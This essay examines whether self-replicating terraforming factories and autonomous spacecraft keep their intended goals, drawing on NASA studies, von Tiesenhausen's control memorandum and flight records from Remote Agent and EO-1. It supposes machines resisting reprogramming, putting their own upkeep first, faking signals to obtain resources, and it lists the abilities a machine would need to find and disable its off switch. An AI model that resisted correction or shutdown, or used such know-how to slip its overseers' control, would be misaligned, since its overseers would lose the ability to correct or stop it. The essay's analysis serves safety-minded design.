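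Meanwhile, a second seed replicates on the Moon for 18 years. The resulting factory spends seven years making a sunshade and ten launching it to a point between Venus and the Sun. The sunshade arrives about 50 years after the project begins, just after the impact. Venus's crust then takes about 300 years to cool to 100 °C, the highest temperature at which the factories can operate. A third seed then lands and produces 59 billion factories in 26 years. These factories make a breathable atmosphere in another 134 years.

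These stages add up to about 510 years. Cooling to a comfortable temperature would nominally take 650 years, but Freitas hopes that water released from the crust would speed it up. He estimates that the whole project would take 500 to 600 years or more. Edwin Kite and Robin Wordsworth, two planetary scientists interviewed in *Terraforming Mars* (Pethokoukis, 2025), also think that changing the climate of Venus would take centuries. They add that nobody has yet achieved the propulsion needed to move objects large enough to irrigate a cooled Venus.

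The machines' work on Venus would never end, because something must permanently block half the sunlight. Freitas suggests maintaining the sunshade or having the factories make and maintain a layer of reflective balloons. If the chosen shield failed, Venus would become unbearably hot again. Stork and DeBenedictis calculate that Mars would lose a negligible amount of air to space for at least 100 million years, so the machines there could eventually stop if the oxygen stayed out of the rocks.

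### The switch that nobody designed

The change from growth to production matters most for the stability of values, but Freitas gives it a single sentence. When the factories cover Mars, the system "then reconfigures to produce and release oxygen gas". On Venus, the planetary factory "can then be reprogrammed". He doesn't say who or what decides that the planet is full, how that decision reaches billions of factories, or what happens to any it doesn't reach.

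A factory that missed the switch could do a lot of damage. Given enough space and material, it could produce another 18 billion factories in 24 years, less than a tenth of the time set aside for making oxygen. If one factory in a million missed it, there would be 18,000 of them, and they could equal the rest of the fleet in number in about 14 years. On a planet already covered in factories, they would have to take space and material from the other factories.

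Stopping oxygen production is much less urgent. The fleet adds less than half a millibar of oxygen a year, so even a ten-year delay would add less than five millibars. People would have time to notice the mistake and correct it.

Designers could avoid a planet-wide command by writing the switch into the seed's program, perhaps as a rule to stop replicating when a factory has neighbours on every side. Every copy would then have to inherit the rule intact. The rule would have no visible effect on many factories during most of the growth, so a factory with a faulty copy of the rule could still pass NASA's fertility test.

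Freitas also wants the machines to accept new orders. He imagines people telling them to dig in a pattern that forms six million kilometres of canals, and later inheriting a reprogrammable industry that can make a trillion tons of goods a year. Being able to give the machines new orders is a large part of the plan's appeal, but it also exposes them to forged commands for centuries.

### What terraforming researchers propose now

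Most recent proposals for terraforming Mars start by warming the planet and rely on living things to produce the oxygen. In the plan described by DeBenedictis and colleagues, people would first warm Mars by at least 30 °C, then introduce hardy microbes, and finally let a growing biosphere fill the air with oxygen. They think the warming could take well under a century.

Kite and colleagues review three ways to warm Mars. Transparent insulating sheets would trap heat near the ground, mirrors in orbit would send down extra sunlight, and engineered particles in the air would let sunlight in while trapping the planet's heat. According to *Feasibility of keeping Mars warm with nanoparticles* (2024), natural Martian dust lowers daytime temperatures because of its composition and shape, which engineers could change. *Atmospheric dynamics of IR-active particles released from Mars' surface* (2025)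 examines how the particles would move once released and leaves their manufacture for later.

Turyshev assumes the particles would stay aloft for only 30 to 100 days, so factories would have to release roughly three million tons a year to maintain the warming. *3D Global Climate Simulations of Synthetic Mars Warming* (Landefeld and Lesch, 2026) uses a climate model to investigate whether a single release of aluminium particles could start a warming that water vapour then sustains, or whether bright ice in the Hellas basin would hold it back. Kite and colleagues assume the supply must continue.

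The proposals differ most over how long the oxygen would take:

| Source | How the oxygen is made | Oxygen pressure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas | Replicating factories process soil or ice | 150 millibars | About 350 years, including growth |
| Stork and DeBenedictis | Photosynthesis on a warmed planet | 150 millibars | 7,500 to 10,000 years |
| Turyshev | Industry splits water | 210 millibars | 1,000 years, with at least 380 terawatts of power |
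| Turyshev | Photosynthesis, with 0.1% of plant growth permanently buried | 210 millibars | About 10 million years |

The two estimates for photosynthesis differ so much because only one accounts for rotting, which uses up the oxygen plants produced while growing. Stork and DeBenedictis take the productivity of a northern forest and assume all the oxygen stays in the atmosphere. Turyshev counts only the oxygen from plant matter that is buried before it can rot. If only 0.1% is buried, as in one of his cases, plants are not a practical way to make a planet breathable, and machines look better by comparison.

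Turyshev doubts that industry could do it either. His figure of 380 terawatts is about 19 times the world's present energy use, and he finds no credible route to a breathable open atmosphere with foreseeable technology. But he says his verdict would change if people had an industrial base that could sustain enormous flows of power and material for centuries. Freitas's fleet would be such a base, producing 1,800 billion tons of oxygen a year, about 17 times the mass of everything people now extract from the Earth. So Turyshev's objection is serious for ordinary industry, but for replicating factories the main question is whether anyone can build the seed.

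Kite and colleagues see an advantage in biology because organisms already assemble themselves from basic elements and multiply without help. Freitas preferred machines because they could survive harsher conditions and take on new tasks. Each side has identified the other's main weakness, since no machine can yet replicate from raw materials and no known organism can live on the exposed surface of Mars as it is now. One of the roadmap's priorities is to find out whether bioplastic habitats could multiply exponentially, with organisms inside them making the material for more.

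Turyshev recommends starting with covered regions instead of the whole planet. In one of his examples, supplying 100 tons of gas per second for a century raises the pressure over about 117,000 square kilometres to 100 millibars. About 32 million of Freitas's factories could supply gas at that rate, and a single seed could produce them in 18 years. The fleet would be more than 500 times smaller than the one that covers Mars, but would take only a quarter less time to grow. The smaller fleet would be much easier to count and inspect, but it would not need many fewer generations of copying.

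There are also reasons to wait. Kite and colleagues endorse searching thoroughly for Martian life first, studying the planet's geological record before disturbing it, and not irreversibly using up resources that later generations may need. Freitas's factories would dig up the top few metres of that record across the whole planet within a few centuries, and could destroy any life near the surface before anyone found it. Kite and colleagues quote an estimate that robots could check most of the remaining likely places for only a few billion dollars. A thirty-year delay would lengthen a 350-year project by less than a tenth.

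DeBenedictis and colleagues add that any method of warming must be controllable and reversible within years. They would begin with a small field test on Mars, followed by a moderate, temporary warming to check the climate models. Airborne particles suit this approach because they settle and the planet cools again if the factories break down or people decide to stop. But replicating factories, if left alone, keep multiplying until something stops them or they run out of room.

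## Design documents on objectives and learning

Freitas didn't settle who or what would end the growth of his factories. In an earlier NASA memorandum, *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems*, von Tiesenhausen (1982) gives that job to a controller in charge of a field of factories. He thanks Freitas for his advice and presents the scheme as a very first approach to a complex problem. Documents like this one are relevant to the stability of values because they specify which parts of a machine can change after deployment and who can change them.

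### Three control systems

Von Tiesenhausen compares a single factory to a living cell, a field of many identical factories to tissue, and several fields with different products to an organ. The factories in a field work independently, except that they share a power supply and a system that collects what they make.

Each factory has an internal control system with a fixed program. The system holds an exact model of how the factory should be running and compares readings with it. When the two differ, the system makes corrections until they match again, for example by sending more power to a furnace that is too cold. Von Tiesenhausen thought that a factory could, in theory, run on this system alone in a fully known and unchanging environment.

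An external control system handles the factory's surroundings by reducing them to a limited number of standard situations, each with a stored response. It treats all objects of one type as interchangeable. It ignores any signal below a set threshold, and in an emergency it raises all the other thresholds until the emergency response is complete. Part of its memory starts empty. When the factory meets a situation that the internal system can't handle, the external system can learn a response, which then becomes part of its fixed program. A factory that went through a bad winter early on might therefore keep its response to that winter permanently. Its offspring would presumably start with that part of their memory empty and learn their own responses.

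The third system, an "intelligent" one, is optional. It is meant to handle situations that nobody could have programmed for, and its functions include learning, reasoning and judgement. Its parts include a store of beliefs, a "motivational store" and an index that links actions to motives. The motivational store would presumably hold many of the system's values, but von Tiesenhausen doesn't explain what goes into it or who could alter it.

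He does restrict the intelligent system. It exists only at the top level of the organisation, partly to prevent conflicting actions, and has no access to the internal systems. It can coordinate and amplify the work of the external systems but must act within their priorities. This separates the part that learns most freely from the programs that keep the factories running.

In this scheme, the seed also carries the master plan for the whole field, but it passes on only the subordinate programs and keeps the supervisory program for itself. A field of a thousand factories would then have one copy of the rule for ending growth, and ordinary replication could not corrupt it. But if the seed breaks down, its offspring have no spare copy. A very large project would also need many fields, each with its own supervisor. If Freitas's 18 billion Martian factories worked in fields of a thousand, there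 would be 18 million supervisory programs, and copying errors would matter again.

### When a factory and its field conflict

According to von Tiesenhausen, the fundamental responsibility of a single factory's control system is to keep the factory fully functional in all foreseeable circumstances. This responsibility "nominally overrides" every other requirement, to a degree that depends on how complex the factory is and how predictable its surroundings are.

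Putting self-protection first is sensible up to a point. If a dust storm halves the power supply, a factory should keep its furnace from cracking and let oxygen output fall for a while, since a broken factory makes no oxygen. AI theorists expect machines with many different goals to end up protecting themselves as a means to those goals, but here the designer makes self-protection the top priority.

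The field controller also regulates the number of factories, ends growth when the field reaches its planned capacity, and reprograms any factory in which copying has introduced errors.

Ending growth need not conflict with keeping a factory functional, because a factory can work perfectly without replicating. Von Tiesenhausen suggests that each factory could dismantle its replication machinery when it has finished replicating and use the parts for production. Freitas's switch would then change the factory physically as well as changing its program. But the factory's internal model would have to change first, or the internal system would treat the missing machinery as damage and try to repair it. Von Tiesenhausen also wants factories to be able to convert part of their production plant back into replication machinery if the field needs to grow again.

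Reprogramming is more likely to cause a conflict. A copying error could alter one factory's internal model so that the factory diverts power from oxygen production to replication. The factory's readings would match the altered model, so its internal system would detect no fault. If the field controller then forced the factory to make more oxygen, the readings would stop matching, and the internal system would act to restore the faulty division of power, just as it would restore the correct one in a healthy factory.

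The memorandum contains no rule for settling such a conflict. The most natural reading is that the priority on staying functional ranks only a factory's own tasks, and that the field controller has authority over all of them. Von Tiesenhausen calls the field's programs supervisory and the factory's subordinate, and the word "nominally" leaves room for exceptions. On this reading, the controller prevails as long as the factory accepts new programs. However, the instruction to accept them is part of the factory's program, and a copying error could remove it. The controller could still cut the power it distributes, but each factory has its own storage and backup sources and might not stop at once.

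The controller also has to find the faulty factory, and von Tiesenhausen doesn't explain how. An oxygen shortage would show up at the collection point, and heavy consumption in the power supply. But a factory that had merely stopped accepting new programs would look normal until the controller sent it one.

People could in principle settle all these conflicts, but the memorandum's closing list of unanswered questions includes how far they should intervene in the three levels, at what points and in what form.

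### Whether people could still switch the machines off

NASA's 1980 study discusses human control in a section that the team had little time for and described as a blueprint for further work. It starts from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws. Asimov ranks self-protection last, whereas von Tiesenhausen gives a factory's upkeep nominal priority over everything else. The team thought the laws described what people need but not how to achieve it.

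The main difficulty is that machines able to reprogram themselves might get around any rule. The team considered several safeguards. Designers could build the goals into read-only hardware, but clever software can bypass hardware, and a machine that repairs itself may also be able to rewire itself. They could spread the wiring across the whole machine so that the machine could never analyse all of it at once, but the team doubted this would help. Leaving the wiring out of the machine's stored description of itself would probably fail too, because Laing had shown that a machine can work out its own structure by inspection.

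The team concluded that it would be nearly impossible to guarantee the good behaviour of an intelligent, conscious replicator. It also expected that people could teach such machines right and wrong, and that the machines would probably keep to a moral standard more faithfully than people do, but it offered no evidence for this prediction. The pessimistic argument is better supported, but it concerns only what a machine could do. A machine would also need some reason to remove its own restrictions, which the team acknowledged by referring to machines "desirous of doing so".

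The team then asked whether anyone could build an off switch that outsiders can use and the machine can't circumvent. It found this hard to answer and asked instead what the simplest machine is that could discover and disable such a switch. It reached no firm conclusion, but thought the machine would need at least four abilities:

- forming new concepts
- inspecting itself
- writing its own programs
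- rebuilding or re-equipping itself, especially if the switch is in hardware.

A machine that lacks any one of these four probably couldn't prevent its own shutdown. The team considered it urgent to research whether having all four is enough.

The list helps designers decide what to leave out. A self-repairing factory needs some ability to inspect and rebuild itself, so concept formation and programming are better candidates for omission. But a field built to von Tiesenhausen's plan might have all four abilities, spread among its parts. The internal systems hold models of the factories, the factories can rebuild their own machinery, the field controller rewrites programs, and the intelligent system reasons about new situations. Safety would then depend on the barriers between these parts. The NASA study describes a replicator with no such barrier, whose intelligence could read and update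 the program it inherited, unlike an animal's brain, which cannot edit its DNA. Von Tiesenhausen belonged to the NASA team and both documents appeared in 1982, so even a small group working on the problem had not settled whether a replicator should have such barriers.

Even a working switch might not be enough. The team asked whether Americans could now "unplug" their computers or the Social Security Administration, and thought that undoing the industrial revolution would kill hundreds of millions of people. Settlers who breathed oxygen from Martian factories would be in a similar position. The team also didn't assume that people would want to keep ultimate control.

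If people are far away, the machines could police one another. The team wanted them to resist corrupt commands, detect neighbours that were disrupting the system, and dismantle any machine very different from their own kind, including their own defective offspring. This might remove some copying errors. But each machine would compare others with itself, so a faulty machine would judge healthy ones defective, and machines without an authorised upgrade could mistake it for a defect. If the machines recognised one another by signals instead of close inspection, a machine could fake the signal to obtain repairs and materials. The team expected selection to favour such cheats, and then machines that could detect them, without anyone designing either.

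### Forbidding machines to learn

Ellery and Eiben would leave out the learning system rather than build barriers around it. They propose fixed neural networks built from vacuum tubes, because a lunar factory could make tubes from only a few materials, such as tungsten, nickel and glass. But tubes are bulky, and even a modest processor has 2,200 logic gates, so a general-purpose computer would be enormous. Instead, a 3D printer would read a program from magnetic memory and print a neural network for each task.

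Each artificial neuron in the network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, and switches on if the total passes a threshold. The weights determine what the network does, and they would stay fixed after training. Ellery and Eiben report a two-neuron circuit of this kind that steers a small desktop robot around obstacles, a far simpler task than running a factory. They suggest the 302 neurons of a nematode worm as a possible minimum for a simple but robust set of behaviours.

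The case for fixed weights is that behaviour stays "both known and controlled". Engineers can test a network before launch and expect the same responses years later. An oxygen factory with fixed weights could not learn from a run of bad winters to put stored power first, but it also couldn't learn anything useful from them.

The need to tune each newly built circuit weakens this guarantee. Suppose a robot should turn away from an obstacle when its sensor reading multiplied by a weight exceeds 1. With a weight of 2, it turns when the reading reaches 0.5. If the printer produces a weight of 1.6, the robot doesn't turn until the reading reaches 0.625, when it is closer to the obstacle. Someone or something has to raise the weight by 25%, and any mechanism that can do that could also change the weight later when it shouldn't. Two factories with identical stored programs could therefore behave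 differently even if neither has learned anything.

Tuning may be separable from learning. A parent factory could feed test signals to each new circuit, adjust the weights until the responses matched those in the stored program, and then disconnect the adjusting mechanism. The standard would come from the program and not from the offspring's experience. EvoSphere, Eiben's concept for evolving robots, uses a similar process. New robots learn to use their bodies in a "nursery", and only those that perform as desired replicate. But EvoSphere builds every robot at one central site, and Ellery and Eiben think that centralising production would remove much of the appeal of self-replication. In a scattered population, every parent would need its own nursery and a reliable copy of the tests. Circuits whose parts changed with age would also need retuning long after they left the nursery.

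Ellery and Eiben would also let replicators receive messages but not send them to one another, which would stop them from pooling their computing power. This fits poorly with von Tiesenhausen's plan, in which one replicator supervises the rest and would presumably need reports from them.

One compromise in the design documents is to let machines learn within limits. Designers would give the machine's network a kind of innate knowledge before it starts learning, such as a set of expert rules or a Bayesian network, which represents how likely some events are given others. For machines that evolve, designers could write the score that decides which variants replicate. In unpublished work on a planetary rover chassis, Ellery used such a score to reward designs for how hard they could pull. Nobody has worked out how to build a score like this into a self-replicator.

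For the oxygen factory, shaped learning might mean a permanent rule that oxygen comes before stored power, with freedom to learn when to run each pump. The rule would prevent the factory from learning from the bad winters to put stored power first. But the factory could still learn to send the same gas past the flow meter twice, because the rule only covers priorities.

Ellery and Eiben doubt that shaped learning can provide full control, and argue that "partial control is no control". They consider it worse than none because it gives designers an illusion of control. The warning is reasonable where engineers rely on a limit they haven't tested, but it is too strong as a general principle. Ellery and Eiben's own plan combines several partial controls. Their error-correcting codes make copying errors rare without eliminating them, and they add further layers of defence because any one layer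 might fail. They call for more research on how far designers can shape learning, and say they would give up their scepticism if the evidence went against it.

### Missions that depend on learning

Some designers have made learning central to their space missions. *Autonomous and Autonomic Systems*, by Truszkowski, Hinchey and colleagues, describes a NASA concept called the Autonomous Nano-Technology Swarm (ANTS). In 2004, it was planned for launch between 2020 and 2030. About a thousand one-kilogram spacecraft would explore the asteroid belt. They would not replicate, since a transport ship would assemble them on the way. Around 80% would be workers with one instrument each, while rulers would choose the targets and messengers would relay data. In *Next Generation System and Software Architectures*, Sterritt, Rouff and colleagues expected the swarm to lose 60 to 70% of its members over the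 mission, with collisions a likely cause.

A message from Earth would take about twenty minutes to arrive, too long to prevent a collision. This is a good reason to let the spacecraft act without people, but fixed responses like those in von Tiesenhausen's external system could prevent many collisions. The spacecraft need learning mainly for the science. The swarm would have to survey thousands of asteroids a year, so rulers would learn which types are interesting and which are hard to observe, perhaps because they spin too fast. Workers would learn to skip unpromising asteroids automatically.

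Learning what to ignore is closer to a change of values than learning how to steer is. It can also be hard to undo, because a worker that wrongly learns to skip dark asteroids stops collecting the data that would reveal the mistake. In ANTS the damage would be limited to one mission, but if a self-replicating probe passed on what it had learned, all its descendants could inherit the mistake.

Sterritt and colleagues say that traditional testing is of limited value for a swarm that learns. A test before launch shows only how the machine behaves then, and its behaviour may be different a year later. They propose formal methods, which use mathematics to check whether a design meets a written specification, and report that NASA was developing a notation suited to swarms. In principle, a proof could cover every state that learning might lead to. But the specification could contain a mistake like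 the one with the flow meter, and a proof would not reveal it.

Learning also makes damage harder to detect. In the version of ANTS that Truszkowski and colleagues describe, a spacecraft that detects corruption in its software can request a clean copy from another. This works well against random radiation damage, as long as the donor's copy is sound. Spacecraft that all run the same fixed program can compare their copies bit by bit, but they can't check what they have learned this way, because undamaged spacecraft with different experiences will differ too.

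An earlier NASA prototype for running satellites from the ground, called LOGOS, used a much more restrained kind of learning. One of its software agents repaired faults from a list of known solutions. If it couldn't fix a fault, the system paged a human analyst and the agent stored the analyst's solution for next time, so it learned only what a person had given it. The agent also checked the analyst's commands for anything that might harm the spacecraft, but the analyst could override it. Von Tiesenhausen's memorandum lacks this kind of rule, which settles in advance that a person's decision overrides the machine's self-protection, but which also requires a person who can answer in time.

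A probe near another star could not wait for an answer from Earth, because even the nearest star is more than four light-years away and a question and its reply would take over eight years. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016) argues that a probe would need a high level of autonomy to do sophisticated science there or prepare for later colonisation. Some of the missions it reviews would use AI to build colonies in space or on a planet's surface before people arrived. A fixed program would have to anticipate conditions that nobody had seen up close, so the intelligent system that von Tiesenhausen treated as optional would be much harder to leave out.

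*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) found little research on such probes beyond high-level descriptions. It cites work on the problems of self-reference in self-improving intelligence, which would matter for any probe that rewrote its own program. Designers might try to let a probe learn how to build on an unfamiliar planet while keeping the colony's purpose in a part of the program that the probe could not change. By the NASA team's reasoning, that protection would have to withstand a machine able to inspect, reprogram and rebuild itself, and a probe capable of founding a colony might well need all three abilities.

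## What autonomous spacecraft have done in flight

No spacecraft has flown that could rewrite its own program and rebuild itself. But a few have made plans and carried them out without waiting for people. Engineers have recorded how they gave these spacecraft goals, what they kept under human control and what went wrong.

### Remote Agent

In May 1999, an AI program called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe for testing new technology. On an ordinary mission, people on the ground write every command and specify when to run it. NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) designed Remote Agent to work from goals instead. In *Remote Agent Experiment*, Bernard, Gamble and colleagues give the example of an instruction to photograph certain asteroids over the next week and run the engine 90% of the time.

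A planner turned such goals into a schedule, and dropped low-priority goals if there wasn't time for them all. An executive broke the schedule into commands and sent them. A third part compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to diagnose faults. The executive treated each goal as a condition to maintain for a set period, such as keeping a device on from noon until three. If the device went off at one, the executive would turn it on again, much as von Tiesenhausen's internal control system would correct a cold furnace.

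Remote Agent controlled only the engine, camera, navigation, steering and some power switches. A program in the ordinary flight software carried every message between Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft. On a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's fault protection, this program would cut Remote Agent off and shut it down. According to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999), this helped convince the mission's managers that they could easily take back control. This off switch was outside the program it controlled, as NASA's 1980 study team had wanted. But Remote Agent planned spacecraft activities and did not edit software, so the flight didn't test whether a more capable machine could get around such a switch.

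About two months before the flight, managers decided that Remote Agent must not turn the camera off, because they were worried about temperature changes. The test already included a simulated fault in which the camera switch jammed in the "on" position. Engineers extended this fault to the whole test, so the switch always appeared broken to Remote Agent. They kept the camera on by giving the program false information, without changing its goals. This was fine for two days, but it would be a poor way to control a machine for centuries, since a machine good at diagnosing faults might discover that the switch works.

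The test began on Monday, 17 May. The team soon noticed on a graph that the planner's search for its first plan was following a different path than in rehearsal. This happened because the spacecraft's file of asteroid targets differed from the file on the ground, which gave the planner slightly different goals. It still found a good plan, and Nayak and colleagues count this as evidence that it could cope with last-minute changes. The episode is also a small warning about the stability of values, because the team discovered the mismatch in goals only because the graph looked odd.

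### The deadlock

At about seven on Tuesday morning, the team realised that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine on schedule. Its executive had frozen, but the spacecraft and the rest of the program were working normally.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain the fault. Two tasks in the executive depended on signals from each other. The first kept a count of the signals it had received, and before going to sleep it checked whether the count had risen since it last looked. The tasks froze as follows:

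1. The first task checked the count and found no new signal.
2. Before it went to sleep, the second task sent a signal.
3. The first task had already made its check, so it went to sleep and missed the signal.
4. The second task waited for a reply, which the first could send only after waking up.

Programmers call this a deadlock. They can prevent it by making the check and the sleep a single step that no other task can interrupt, but this code lacked that protection.

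The plan still called for the engine to stop, so this was not value drift. Someone who could see only the engine could not have told the difference, but the ground team could, because it was able to query the program's internal state.

The fault had not appeared in testing because it occurred only if the second task's signal arrived in a very short gap. That timing depends on what else the computer is doing, which testers don't control. A team member quoted in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) said they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. Most of those runs can't have used the best replicas of the spacecraft, since one of those replicas allowed only ten tests in four weeks.

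Even 3,000 clean runs on a perfect replica would not prove that a program never freezes. A program with a one-in-a-thousand chance of freezing on each run still has a 5% chance of getting through all 3,000. A one-in-a-thousand risk may be acceptable for one spacecraft, but in a population of 1.6 million factories, the program would freeze about 1,600 of them each time they all ran it.

A model checker, a tool that works through every possible order of events in a simplified version of a program, might have caught the fault. In 1997, Havelund's group had used one on a different part of the executive and found five errors, one of which had the same pattern as the later deadlock. But the programmers wrote the faulty code after that exercise ended, and nobody checked it in the same way. After the flight, the group looked for the bug without knowing where it was. Starting on a Friday afternoon,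 some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines by eye, and others modelled them and had found the deadlock by Sunday morning. The group had heard that the problem involved communication between two processes, and it recognised the pattern from 1997. Even with that help, finding in a weekend a fault that thousands of runs had missed is a strong argument for checking a seed's program this way before anyone copies it.

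### Flying again with the fault

The ground team sent simple commands to learn more about the problem, then stopped the test on Tuesday. By late afternoon the team had found the cause, and it quickly wrote a fix. Overnight it prepared a new six-hour test to cover the remaining 30% of objectives.

The mission's managers approved the new test but refused the fix, because they thought the fix needed more testing and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours. Remote Agent flew again on Friday with a known fault, while the team stood by with a backup procedure. This was sensible for a short test. In a factory that ran for decades, the fault would probably recur, so the case for fixing it would be much stronger, although a bad fix sent to every factory could do more harm than the original fault.

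On Friday, the deadlock did not recur, but a message about the engine's state got lost on its way to Remote Agent. The program correctly stopped trying to start the engine, but its estimate of the engine's state was wrong from then on. The error was harmless. Bernard and colleagues say the team already knew that Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages. They add that repeating the messages regularly would have avoided the problem.

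JPL reported that Remote Agent met 100% of its objectives in 29 hours of operation followed by another six. The objectives were a list of abilities to demonstrate, such as making a new plan after a failure, so the program could meet all of them and still freeze. The team watched it around the clock, except when the spacecraft turned to photograph asteroids and could not communicate.

Nayak and colleagues believed that the flight had made NASA more willing to use autonomous systems. In *The Remote Agent Experiment*, a talk about debugging the software, Garret (2012) called the experiment a technological success but "a political disaster". He said that no interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control since.

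### A satellite that sets some of its own goals

Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) was a NASA satellite that photographed the Earth from 705 kilometres up. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes software that let the satellite choose some of its own targets. Scientists sent up a list of places to watch, such as Mount Etna. A planner scheduled the pictures, and detectors searched each one for lava, floods, ice or cloud. If they found fresh lava on Etna, the software added a goal to photograph Etna again. If they found nothing, the software could delete the picture.

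EO-1 could add goals that nobody had sent it, but only of kinds that people had programmed in advance. It could not start looking for something that none of its detectors recognised.

Deleting pictures was riskier, because a faulty detector could destroy the evidence of its own mistakes. Cloud or heavy smoke, for example, could make the flood detector fail. As a precaution, the team wanted the validation tests to return both the original picture and the software's decision, even when that decision was to discard the picture, according to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*. A machine that learned what to ignore would need spot checks like this throughout its life.

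A satellite in an orbit like EO-1's can communicate with the ground about eight times a day, for ten minutes at a time, so the average gap is roughly three hours. To protect the satellite between contacts, the engineers ran the new software on its second computer and enforced safety rules at several levels. To keep an instrument from overheating, for instance, staff on the ground checked that every command to turn it on had a matching command to turn it off. The planning software scheduled the two commands together, and both the executive software and the original flight software turned the instrument off if it stayed on too long.

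These layers were not fully independent, because the engineers generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's model of the spacecraft. A mistake in the model could therefore get past both. A factory that gave its copies both a program and the means of checking it would have a similar weakness.

People still managed the spinning wheels that turned the satellite and calculated when it would pass over each target. They also tested every new version of the software for weeks or months. They couldn't test every combination of the 38 variable conditions, because even with only two possible values for each there would be about 270 billion combinations.

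The software had passed all 20 of its validation experiments by May 2004 and became the satellite's main control system that November. By August 2005 it had taken more than 3,000 further sets of observations. *The EO-1 Autonomous Sciencecraft* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2007) describes it as still flying. This is much better evidence than Remote Agent's 35 hours that software can pursue goals reliably for a long time, although the EO-1 software's detectors followed rules that scientists had set and it had frequent contact with the ground.

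The software also helped cut the cost of running EO-1 from $3.6 million to $1.6 million a year, and autonomy accounted for about half the saving. At that rate, supervising a thousand factories would cost $1.6 billion a year. Identical factories would surely be cheaper to supervise than a thousand different satellites, but people could not give each one the attention EO-1 received.

### Mars rovers

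Mars rovers make smaller decisions by themselves. Scientists can describe in advance the kind of rock that interests them, and software called AEGIS then finds a match in the rover's pictures and points an instrument at it.

In December 2025, a signal took about twenty minutes to reach Mars, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, so nobody could have steered the Perseverance rover live. Human drivers normally send it a list of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where it picks up new instructions. The rover compares several possible paths as it drives.

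On 8 and 10 December, engineers at JPL had Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, choose waypoints for the Perseverance rover. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how the model analysed orbital images and slope measurements, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route. The engineers ran the resulting commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres in two and a half hours on the second.

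The model planned on Earth, and people could have rejected the route. The drives are therefore good evidence that a general-purpose AI model can plan a safe route on Mars, but little evidence of what such a model would do if it controlled a rover without supervision. The virtual rover test mainly checked that the commands would work with the rover's software, so people still had to judge whether the route served the mission's purpose.

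### Voyager and repairs from Earth

The Voyager spacecraft have lasted far longer than any of these experiments, partly because people have kept repairing their software. In late 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data. Engineers traced the problem to a failed memory chip that held some of the code for one of the spacecraft's computers. No single location elsewhere in the memory had room for all the missing code, so in 2024 they divided it up, stored the pieces in different places and adjusted them to work together.

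The repaired program did the same job but was no longer identical to the original, so a factory designed to accept only exact copies would have rejected it. If a factory accepted such a repair, engineers would also have to make sure that later copies included it only where it was useful.

A command takes nearly a day to reach Voyager 1, and the reply takes as long to return. This delay was tolerable because the fault was not getting worse. Similar delays within the solar system might be tolerable even for replicating factories. A population that doubles once a year grows by only about 0.4% in two days, so people would have time to send a correction if they noticed a fault and the factories still accepted commands.

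None of the spacecraft described here copied itself, and people could still correct the goals or software of each one. A signal takes more than eight years to travel from the nearest star to Earth and back. If factories there doubled in number every year and each copied a fault, there would be over 250 times as many faulty factories by the time a correction arrived.

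## Calculations on copying errors across generations

How much harm such delays do depends on how often copying introduces faults in the first place. Ellery and Eiben give a formula for copying fidelity that comes from the study of genomes:

F = e^(−RL)

R is the chance of an error in any one bit, L is the program's length in bits, and e is about 2.718. RL is the average number of errors per copy. When RL is much less than one, it is also very nearly the chance that a copy contains an error. The formula assumes that errors occur independently in each bit.

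### Sixteen altered copies

Suppose a factory's program is 10^10 bits long and copying corrupts one bit in 10^15. Then RL is 10^−5, so about one copy in 100,000 differs from its parent. Growing one seed into 1.6 million machines requires about 1.6 million copies, of which about 16 have an altered program. If the population grows to 2.8 × 10^11, about 2.8 million copies are altered.

The length of ten billion bits (1.25 gigabytes) is an assumption, since nobody has written the program for a self-replicating factory. NASA's description of its lunar seed was 27 times as long, and at that length the same error rate would give about 430 altered copies among 1.6 million machines.

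These figures include only new errors. If the altered machines replicate normally, their descendants inherit the errors, and an average of about 138 of the 1.6 million machines end up with a program that differs from the seed's. The actual number can vary widely from this average. Two-thirds of the copying happens in the last generation, where an error affects only one machine, but an error in one of the seed's first two copies would reach a third of the final population, or more than 530,000 machines.

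Nearly half of the average of 138 comes from the less than 1% chance of an error somewhere in the first 728 copies. Engineers could therefore prevent nearly half of the expected damage by checking those 728 programs bit by bit against the original, which would be much less work than checking 1.6 million.

Reducing the number of successive copyings would also help. If the seed made every copy itself, there would still be about 16 altered programs, but no machine would inherit one. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe a civilisation that launches probes directly at other galaxies, with at most two steps between the original culture and any colony. They expect this to leave far less opportunity for evolution. The approach suits a civilisation with the energy output of a star better than a lunar seed, which would need 1.6 million years to make all the copies at one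 a year.

The example depends heavily on the error rate. Ellery and Eiben mention three rates, which give very different results for a program of 10^10 bits:

| Error rate per bit | How Ellery and Eiben describe it | Average errors per copy | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | Typical in spacecraft communications | 10,000 | Effectively none |
| 10^−9 | Routinely achievable in space systems | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
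| 10^−15 | Desirable | 0.00001 | All but 1 in 100,000 |

At the routine rate, a machine thirteen generations from the seed would carry about 130 errors. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, a 2016 paper, proposes that runaway copying errors explain the absence of alien probes.

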